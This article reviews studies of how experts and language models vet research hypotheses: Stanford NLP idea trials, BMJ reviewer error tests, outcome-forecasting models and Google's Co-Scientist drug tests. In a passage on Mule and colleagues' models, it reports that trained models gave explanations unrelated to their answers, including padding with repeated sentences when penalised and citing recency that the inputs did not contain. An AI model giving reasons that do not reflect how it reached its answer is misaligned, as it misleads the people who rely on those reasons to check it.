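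Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They spent about half an hour on each, and 80 of the reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was significant whether the researchers analysed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but chance could explain that gap.

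Si picked a second set of AI ideas by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the program's, and other experts rated his set a little higher on every measure. These ratings can't show whether the ideas he picked worked any better.

The ratings also give some evidence of how experts vet ideas. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85), almost as strongly with novelty, and only weakly with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers did not agree much with one another. When the researchers split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% expected by chance.

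### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave these ideas to researchers to carry out. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours of work, they submitted their code and a short paper.

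Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows how the average scores changed.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
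| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score given before the work was a guess about how well the method would do, while the one given afterwards was based on the actual results. On the later scale, a 3 meant that the method mostly did no better than existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results. The average AI idea scored about halfway between the two, and the average human idea scored just below 5. The average overall scores of both groups corresponded to rejection at a major conference.

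The second panel may have been somewhat stricter, since the human ideas' overall score also fell. But strictness alone would not explain why the AI ideas lost almost two points on effectiveness while the human ideas lost almost none.

Poor execution does not seem to explain it either. Reviewers gave the code for both groups the same average score and found the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas. But people spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. The AI ideas may have needed less work, or they may have received too little.

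### A clear fall and an uncertain final gap

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. For effectiveness, the p-value was 0.003 after adjustment for the number of comparisons, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But when Si and colleagues compared only the final scores, with one average per idea, the gap was not significant on any measure (p = 0.27 for effectiveness).

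These results are compatible because the two tests compare different quantities. The AI ideas were 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas for effectiveness before the work and 0.66 points behind afterwards. Their scores therefore fell by 1.83 points more, a difference that is much easier to detect than 0.66 points among 43 projects of very uneven quality.

Another reason Si and colleagues give is that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. This can't have helped much here, because subtracting an early score removes variation only if ideas that score high early also tend to score high later, and in this study they hardly did.

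When the researchers counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall. But four or five reviewers judged each project, so their scores were not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The test with one score per idea is safer. It doesn't settle whether the AI ideas turned out worse than the human ones, but the experts had clearly overestimated them.

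Part of the fall may have occurred because top-ranked ideas tend to turn out worse than their rankings suggest. The ranking program could pick out the kind of paper that conference reviewers accept, and reviewers from the same field may have liked the same features in the proposals. A laboratory would face the same problem if it let a model rank the model's own ideas before people read them.

### What the reviewers had missed

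Reviewers of the written proposals often assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Another found the outcome hard to predict and warned that the method might not work at all. These reviewers recognized that they didn't know how the experiments would turn out, but they still had to score the ideas.

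The finished projects showed that a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks did not do markedly better than a simple prompt asking for empathy, and that another, Adaptive Contextual Pruning, needed a great deal of computing. The reviewers also found problems with the experiments. One project used different measures from earlier work on the same problem, and another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives even though well-known benchmarks existed.

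Some faults were in the proposals from the start. One AI idea called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset that does not exist. Another named two real datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed. A careful reader could have found these errors with a search, which takes much less work than a three-month project. Better vetting would catch faults like these, but only a test is likely to reveal others, such as a method that doesn't work.

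The AI proposals also tended to include more work than could be done in three months. Several planned to recruit experts or native speakers to rate a model's answers. One reviewer had said that such a plan could be a major contribution of the idea. The person carrying out the idea replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that human ratings were missing.

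Six AI ideas had their human raters removed in this way, and no human ideas did. This change could have put the AI ideas at an unfair disadvantage, so Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six projects. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Both groups had about three other changes per project, and the researchers checked that none altered the central method.

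### How little the early scores predicted

The average effectiveness score for human ideas barely changed, but experts' ratings of individual ideas hardly predicted their final scores. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was only 0.02. For AI ideas it was 0.17, so by the *rz* formula, an idea rated two standard deviations above average would be expected to score only about a third of a standard deviation above average once carried out.

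AI ideas that seemed more exciting at first tended to be less exciting when finished, with a correlation of −0.32. These figures are all imprecise. With 24 AI projects, the true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

The study may also understate the reviewers' ability. Only two to four people rated each proposal, and a larger panel would have given steadier scores. The ranking program had also removed most of the AI ideas it rated weak, which made it harder for reviewers' scores to separate good ideas from bad among those that remained.

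All the ideas concerned prompting, partly because researchers could test them with little hardware. A biologist who vets drug candidates uses different knowledge and encounters different mistakes, so the figures may not apply to that work. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model. Newer models may produce better ideas but may also make weak ones sound more convincing, so the reviewers' task would not necessarily be easier.

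### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two ideas would perform better, so that nobody had to decide what a rating of 6 means for a single idea. They took pairs of methods that published papers had compared directly, removed the results from the descriptions, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with numerical scores) as the better one.

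For the comparison with people, the researchers recruited 25 NLP experts, five for each of five topics. Each expert spent about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained further on earlier results was right for 29 pairs, or 64.4%.

Forty-five pairs are too few to rank the panels and the model firmly. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 63% for the panels and from about 50% to 77% for the model. The model got only seven more pairs right than the panels did. If their answers were independent, the interval for the model's lead would run from 5 percentage points behind to 36 ahead. The panels showed no sign of being able to predict the winners, but the experiment doesn't rule out modest skill.

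Wen and colleagues also report an accuracy of 60.0% for the best expert on each topic. They chose these experts by their scores on the same pairs, so luck inflates the figure. If five people on each topic guessed nine pairs by coin toss, the best of the five would average about 69%. The real experts tended to agree with each other, which lowers the best score expected from chance, but 60% is still no evidence that some of them could predict results.

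Unlike the experts, the model had to answer each question twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. But its makers had trained it on 6,000 past comparisons and given it a program that searched for related papers. The experts relied mainly on their experience and a few minutes of thought.

Choosing between two published methods is also harder than most vetting, because other researchers had already rejected the hopeless ideas and thought both methods worth testing. An expert who can't tell which of two reasonable methods will work better may still be very good at rejecting a drug that cannot reach its target. The result applies mainly to the last stage of vetting, when a laboratory has a shortlist of plausible ideas and can test only a few.

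### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have tested experts on an easier task, finding mistakes deliberately added to a paper. The experimenters know what the mistakes are, so they can tell who was right without waiting for a result.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in 1998. They took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor making the reviewers sign their reports helped them find more errors.

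Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They sent every reviewer the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Some reviewers took a course or worked through a training package, while a control group did neither. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

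On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve the ability to detect errors.

Reviewers can reject a bad paper after finding one fatal flaw, so the share of errors they missed is not the share of bad papers they would pass. But reviewers who missed errors did tend to be more lenient. In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

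More reviewers would help. If each found a random 29% of the errors, as in the first paper, three would together find about 64%. The real figure would probably be lower because reviewers can share blind spots. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study.

These reviewers had a full description of the methods and results. Someone vetting an AI hypothesis usually has much less, perhaps a paragraph and a few references. Some errors can't appear in so short a text, but the reader also has less material to check for signs of a problem.

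### What makes a weak idea look good

Vetting relies largely on reasons, and the experiments on research ideas give some signs of what influences experts. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the idea with the more complex mathematics did worse, and found that experts often chose that idea anyway. This finding rests on few cases, since people judged only 45 pairs in all.

The Stanford reviewers gave credit for ambitious plans, such as the study with native speakers that never took place. Their overall scores depended far more on excitement than on feasibility. The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human ones' 902, but the study doesn't show that length raised the scores.

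None of this evidence isolates the effect of a fluent explanation. To measure that effect, experimenters would have to show one group a wrong suggestion with the AI system's reasons and another group the same suggestion without them, then compare how often each group accepts it. Every proposal in the Stanford studies had a motivation section, so the appeal of the idea can't be separated from the appeal of its explanation.

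*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* withheld the reasoning from its AI verifier. A laboratory could also withhold it from a human reader until that person has written down how likely the claim seems. Nobody in these experiments tried this, so its effect on false passes is unknown.

### Models that forecast results

If experts have trouble choosing from a shortlist, a model that has learned from many past results might do better. Wen and colleagues report that their trained model was right on 77% of their full set of 1,585 pairs, which covered computer vision and robotics as well as language. The sampling error is about two percentage points. Without the extra training, the same model was right on about 51%. Each pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model could not have read the answer in that data.

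In the yield formula, a checker that picks the good idea over the bad one 77% of the time has *s* = 0.77 and *f* = 0.23, so it multiplies the odds of a good idea by about 3.3. At 64.4%, the multiplier is 1.8, and at the panels' 48.9% it is slightly below 1. The reviewers in the worked example multiplied the odds by 8, much better than anyone did in these experiments, although rejecting poor ideas from a raw list may be easier.

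A model can also score well through shortcuts. Papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a model could do well by picking whichever idea seems newer. Wen and colleagues found that the model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on its accuracy.

They then used a language model to suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. The trained model averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. When the shortcut was more complex mathematics, the accuracies were 79.7% and 73.8%. The model therefore seems to share some of people's weakness for these shortcuts, but it does not depend on them.

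The researchers also asked the model to predict whether new ideas from unpublished projects in the Stanford study would beat an existing method. It was right for 21 of 33 projects (63.6%), but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so this could be luck. If most of the new ideas lost, always predicting that they would lose might also have done well.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of NLP methods and used them to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Training raised its accuracy from 20% to 77.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

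An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The small model was right for 71% of the pairs with the smallest gap between the two ideas and about 85% of the others. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so this was not strictly a forecast of later research.

The advantage shrank on unfamiliar subjects. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, including speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the five versions of the small model that had scored at least 68% on language tasks scored 41% to 49%. GPT-5 scored up to 46%. These scores are better than guessing, but a laboratory that relied on the models would often discard the better idea. On the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues, the best small model reached 67.5%, compared with 77% for their own trained system.

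Mule and colleagues have not yet measured how much such a model would help to shortlist new ideas. Both groups trained their models on published methods, most of which had worked well enough for somebody to report them. An unfiltered list from a hypothesis generator would contain many ideas of a kind that is rarely published, and the models have had little chance to learn how such ideas fail.

The small models' explanations also sometimes had little to do with their correct answers. Mule and colleagues trained some versions to give reasons before choosing. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another, the most accurate of the small models on Wen and colleagues' pairs, often gave the reason that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

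## What thousands of scientists said about AI hypotheses for their own papers

The Stanford reviewers judged ideas in a single branch of computer science. Researchers at the University of Chicago asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses about a problem each had already worked on. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, report 25,139 sets of ratings and describe the study as the largest of its kind.

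Nobody tested the hypotheses for the survey, so the ratings show which ideas scientists favour when vetting, but not whether those ideas are right.

### How the survey worked

The Chicago team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), all from after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The team left out the main preprint site for mathematics and computing, partly because language models train heavily on its papers.

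For each paper, the team used OpenAI's o3-mini model to extract the research question, some background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. It then gave 26 language models only the question and the background and asked them for new hypotheses. In one example, the question was why people who borrow as a group repay small loans more reliably than people who borrow alone. The authors hypothesized that group members monitor and pressure one another.

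Sometimes a question reveals the hypothesis, as in "does A increase B?" To detect this, the team had a model reword 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each and measured how close in meaning the rewordings were to the originals. Since 95% of the rewordings scored above 0.82, the team discarded any question or background with a sentence whose similarity to the hypothesis exceeded that score. Some leaks were still possible, because 5% of rewordings fell below the cut-off and two of the 26 systems could search the web, where the preprints were public.

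Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (how easily an experiment could test the idea) and probability of being true. The authors also rated their willingness to adopt each idea, measured as how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 gave usable ratings. They resembled the people who didn't respond in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. The team had no such comparison for attitudes to AI, although early versions of the invitation drew hostile messages from some scientists and enthusiastic ones from others. Unlike the Stanford reviewers, the participants knew the ideas came from AI. The newest models in the survey date from 2025, so the ratings may not apply to current ones.

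### What scientists favoured

Scientists were told to rate a hypothesis's probability by how believable it sounded, and that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive. This rating had the most influence on their willingness to adopt a hypothesis. When a scientist rated one of two otherwise equal ideas a point more probable, willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and one for novelty added 0.12. Probability mattered slightly more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more in those two fields.

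Choosing plausible ideas raises the yield only if those ideas are true more often, and in the Stanford experiments experts' expectations hardly predicted the results. Choosing this way also makes it harder to find ideas that people would not have considered, and finding them is one reason to use a hypothesis generator.

Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. When an AI hypothesis was 0.1 more similar to their own, they rated it about 0.34 points more probable and 0.32 points less novel. Even when two ideas had the same quality ratings, scientists were 0.13 points more willing to adopt the one that was 0.1 more similar. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single influence on adoption, but they compare the effect of moving along the whole similarity scale with the effect of one extra point on a nine-point rating. A 0.1 difference in similarity affected willingness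 to adopt about as much as one point of feasibility.

This preference may have been reasonable, because the authors had already studied the problem. If their data supported their hypothesis, they had good reason to believe a similar one, though less reason to write a new paper about it. The survey can't show whether the preference came from what they knew or from a liking for their own ideas, but either way their vetting would favour hypotheses they might have reached without AI.

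Senior scientists rated the quality of AI ideas about the same as junior scientists did, but were less willing to adopt them. The gap between the most and least cited people in a field was only 0.16 points overall, but it was about 0.5 points in social science, compared with roughly 0.1 in the other fields.

Social scientists also gave AI ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues argue that this scepticism is justified, because models imitate a consensus that social science often lacks. But each scientist rated only ideas about their own paper, so we can't tell from the survey whether the ideas were worse or social scientists were stricter.

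### Models rarely propose that nothing is there

A null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship. A model that proposes five reasons why a supplement improves memory has left out the null hypothesis that the supplement doesn't.

The Chicago team trained a program to recognise null hypotheses and applied it to the human and AI ideas. Scientists rarely proposed them, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to models seeing few examples in training, because null results often go unpublished. The team's request for "publishable" hypotheses may also have contributed. Nobody asked the models for null hypotheses, so the result doesn't show that they are unable to write them.

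Every idea on such a list assumes that there is an effect, so even a person who picks the best one may be wrong. The person has to add the possibility of no effect. An experiment with a control group tests that possibility anyway, so leaving it out matters most when people act on an idea after vetting alone.

Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for null claims. The share of papers with at least one had been rising, but it fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This fits the idea that language models discourage null claims, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the drop.

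### How varied the ideas are

A long list of hypotheses may contain only a few kinds of idea. In the Chicago survey, ordinary chat models gave similar answers to the same question, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more varied ones.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science with ideas from nine models. For each paper, the researchers gave the models the titles and abstracts of four to eight related earlier studies and asked for a new idea. They then had one of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, classify all the ideas, including its own, by motive and method.

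About 12% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the AI ideas. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the models to look for gaps across the papers, but the pattern persisted when Chen and colleagues changed the wording. The human ideas also included only those that had become papers, while the AI ideas were unselected.

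Chen and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the range of ideas. When they turned it on in two models, the share of ideas about connecting separate research rose from 50% to 71% in one and from 52% to 59% in the other. This does not necessarily contradict the Chicago result, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of motive and method. A model could cover more subjects while using the same plan for each.

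Asking a second model for ideas may not add much variety either. When two of the models worked from the same earlier studies, their ideas were closer to each other than to the human idea. A laboratory that vets a list of AI ideas may therefore be reviewing many versions of the same approach.

### A simulation of shared errors

Bao and colleagues used a simulation to explore what could happen if a whole field relied on similar AI tools. In it, many studies estimate the same quantity, and the field averages their results. If the random error in one study has a variance of 1, the expected squared error of the average is:

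error = *B*<sup>2</sup> + *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of studies, *B* is a bias that all of them share, and *ρ* is the correlation between their random errors. Adding studies shrinks only the last term. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million studies reduce random error no more than five independent ones would.

In the simulation, a field that doesn't use AI produces three studies per question, with almost independent errors (*ρ* = 0.01). A field that relies entirely on AI produces 30, but their errors have a correlation of 0.2 and they share a bias of 0.1. The team also assumed that 90% of results on the null side go unpublished without AI and 98% with it. Leaving out these results makes small effects look larger than they are.

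The table shows "net knowledge" (1 minus the error), so higher is better. Bao and colleagues report the figures for full AI use, and the other figures follow from their formulas and settings.

| | No AI | Full AI use |
|---|---|---|
| All results published | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Most null results missing | 0.50 | 0.47 |

With these settings, the gain from more studies outweighs the harm from shared errors unless null results are missing. Bao and colleagues find that a mix of human and AI research does best, with less AI in fields that already have many studies.

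The simulation shows only what could happen in real research, because the team chose the settings. The survey found that models propose few null hypotheses, but it did not measure how many null results go unpublished.

### Replacing the human judge

An AI judge could vet far more hypotheses than people can. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure of quality, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

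When asked directly which of two hypotheses was better, the best AI judge chose the same one as the scientist about 60% of the time. But the judges' answers often changed when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

The team then trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of biology hypotheses, its judgments matched the scientist's 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. It did about as well in social science, except on novelty, where the match rate was 64%.

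The trained model was also given the author's own hypotheses, so it may have succeeded partly by matching AI ideas to them. A laboratory looking for a first hypothesis on a new problem would have none to give it. The model also learned what scientists like, whereas Wen and colleagues trained theirs on which methods had worked.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues examined how often human reviewers agree, using reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computing. When one reviewer scored a paper higher than another reviewer scored a second paper, a separate pair of reviewers ranked the two papers the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may reflect how strict each reviewer was, because different people scored the two papers. The reviewers also had complete papers to read, so the trained model's higher figures do not show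 that it vets hypotheses better than people do.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. If each ranking had the same chance of being right and the mistakes were independent, 61% agreement would mean each was right about 73% of the time. Reviewers who share tastes could agree just as often and be right less often.

### How researchers check AI output

Vetting can only contain errors if people do it. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 457 software-engineering researchers, and respondents recommended human oversight and verification to reduce the risks of AI. The evidence on what researchers do in practice comes mostly from their use of AI for code and references, not hypotheses.

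*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers each described one task they had done with AI and how they judged the result. About 53% said they ran the code, 23% inspected its output and 19% read the code. Only 3% mentioned a set of automated tests, and 2% said they asked a colleague or another expert to check the result. Some respondents may have done more than they reported. Nearly all of them worked in the United States, and the response rate is unknown.

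Code that runs without errors can still calculate the wrong thing, and if it analyses data from an experiment, the mistake can make a false hypothesis pass the test. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task without it.

A smaller survey in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false citations, found that 13 of 75 researchers cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. Among 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. These samples are too small for precise estimates, but a false reference can mislead anyone who vets a hypothesis by looking at its citations.

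## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by AI

Nobody tested the hypotheses in the Chicago survey, but other groups have tested ideas from AI systems in the laboratory, mostly to look for new uses for existing drugs.

### How Co-Scientist ranks its own ideas

Google first presented Co-Scientist, which runs on the language model Gemini 2.0, in a February 2025 preprint. According to Nature, Google designed it for all scientific fields, but the first tests have focused on biomedicine.

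A scientist gives the system a research goal, and one agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. A reviewing agent drops ideas that look flawed or already known, then breaks the rest into their assumptions and checks each assumption separately. A ranking agent compares the remaining hypotheses in pairs, and another agent rewrites or combines the highest-ranked ones. The new versions are ranked against the originals, and the cycle repeats.

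The ranking uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points and takes points from the hypotheses it beats. If A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 200 Elo points means about a 76% chance of winning. In Co-Scientist, a language model compares two hypotheses, sometimes after a simulated debate, and picks one as better, whereas the moves on the board decide a chess game.

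A high tournament rating predicts which hypotheses the model will pick, but it is not evidence that they are true. Gemini both writes and judges the hypotheses, so a mistake it learned in training can help one win. Even if every hypothesis is false, one will still win the tournament. Since the system keeps rewriting hypotheses to win more matches, a rating can also rise when only the wording has improved.

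Google's team compared the ratings with known answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The ratings therefore give some indication of correctness, at least for questions that people have already answered. Experiments are needed to find out whether they also do so for open research questions.

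### From 2,300 drugs to a few tests on leukaemia cells

For cancer, the team started with 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, or 75,900 possible pairs. It kept only the pairs that passed cut-offs on two scores, one from Co-Scientist's own reviews and one from the Cancer Dependency Map, a public database of the genes that different cancer cells need to survive. A clinician then removed candidates that seemed implausible.

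Six specialists in blood diseases and cancer rated 78 of the resulting proposals, about one for every thousand possible pairs. Co-Scientist had written them in the style of a grant application, and the specialists mostly gave them good ratings. Like the Stanford reviewers' first scores, these ratings were opinions about a written plan. The team did not test all 78, so the study can't show whether the proposals with better ratings worked more often.

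The laboratory tests were on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose five drugs from 30 high-ranking candidates. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The team also tested three candidates that had no earlier laboratory evidence of activity against this leukaemia. One, an experimental compound called KIRA6, was active in several leukaemia cell lines.

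Three of the five drugs succeeded, a yield of 60%, but with so few drugs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The study also lacks a comparison with the candidates the experts passed over. Some of those might also have succeeded, because many drugs harm cancer cells at a high enough dose. Without that comparison, the 60% could reflect good ideas from Co-Scientist, good choices by the experts, or an easy test.

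The first three drugs were not new ideas in leukaemia research either. Abhishek Maiti and colleagues, for example, had already given binimetinib to patients with a genetic subtype of the disease, and reported in 2019 that it had little effect on its own. A hypothesis can pass the reviews, the experts and the cell test even when a trial in patients has already had discouraging results.

### Five choices for liver fibrosis

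The best-known test of Co-Scientist compared its choices with a scientist's. Liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, develops when cells called myofibroblasts produce too much collagen. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system how epigenomic changes, which affect how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to fibrosis. They told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that the paper's data came from a single prompt and response, which makes it less likely that they picked the best of many attempts.

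Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein that control how cells use their genes. For comparison, the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz, one of the authors, chose two other targets from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. It added each drug with TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, and measured how much the collagen-producing cells glowed under a microscope.

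| Target | Who chose it | Compounds tested | Did they reduce fibrosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762 and ZEN-3694 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes this as a test of five drugs, three from Co-Scientist and two from Peltz, but it involved seven compounds for five targets. Counted by compound, Co-Scientist had four successes out of five. However, three of those four drugs block the same protein, so they are not separate successes for the hypothesis. Counting by target is fairer, and gives Co-Scientist two successes out of three and Peltz none out of two.

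Five targets are too few to tell whether Co-Scientist chose better than Peltz. If exactly two of the five work and who chose them makes no difference, three of the ten possible pairs of successes are both Co-Scientist's, so this result would occur 30% of the time by luck. Even a perfect split, with all three AI targets working and both of Peltz's failing, would occur 10% of the time by luck, so no result from this comparison could have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 30% with reasonable reliability, the team would have needed about 42 targets from each side.

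The comparison also involved only one scientist, Peltz, who chose targets that were not on the AI system's list. A specialist working alone might well have chosen some of the AI system's targets. Peltz had evidence for his choices, since EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Either those mouse results don't carry over to people, or the organoids missed a real effect. The organoids contain no immune cells, so a drug that works through immune cells could fail this test and still help a patient.

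The experiment does provide evidence about the individual drugs. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs, and three with a known effect on fibrosis also worked in the organoids, which suggests that organoids can be used to identify useful drugs. The epigenomic drugs that blocked fibrosis did so at doses that were not toxic to the cells, and they also increased the number of normal liver cells. Co-Scientist had suggested two of the methods for studying the effects in more detail, which measured gene activity in single cells and changes in how their DNA was packed.

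Google DeepMind highlights that vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked 91% of a damage response. The figure refers to changes in DNA packing. TGFβ significantly altered the packing around 636 genes, and with vorinostat that number was 91% lower. This is a large effect, but not a 91% reduction in scarring. Another drug in the study, which blocks the TGFβ receptor, prevented all of the changes.

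The idea's novelty is also debatable. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in the same passage they cite experiments in which the drug reduced liver fibrosis in rodents. Co-Scientist had picked out a neglected lead with some support, which is useful but easier than coming up with a new one. Several of the authors work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and may own its stock.

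### An answer the researchers already had

Co-Scientist's most widely reported success needed no new experiment. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues describe giving the system a question they had thought about for more than ten years and had recently studied in experiments they had not yet published.

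The question was how certain pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria. These pieces travel like a bacteriophage, or phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA and its tail attaches to a bacterium, and the type of tail determines which bacteria the phage can enter. The pieces of DNA make their own heads but must take tails from phages. Penadés's group had found that the pieces use tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer.

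Slashdot spread the story in *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025), but a reader's comment under it called the claim a lie and quoted a *New Scientist* report. Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal phage tails, and Co-Scientist's input included that paper.

The 2023 paper did not contain the full answer. The team then thought the elements could take tails only from phages that were infecting the same cell. The team later discovered that the elements can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published, but in separate places, and that the system had put them together. This resembles Swanson's work on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, except that Co-Scientist received a paper that already contained much of the answer.

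The magazine suggested that Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it missed the limitation that had misled the researchers. If so, an expert on the team asked to vet this hypothesis in 2023 might have rejected it for what looked like a good reason. The experiment came first, which may be the only reason the team didn't reject a correct hypothesis.

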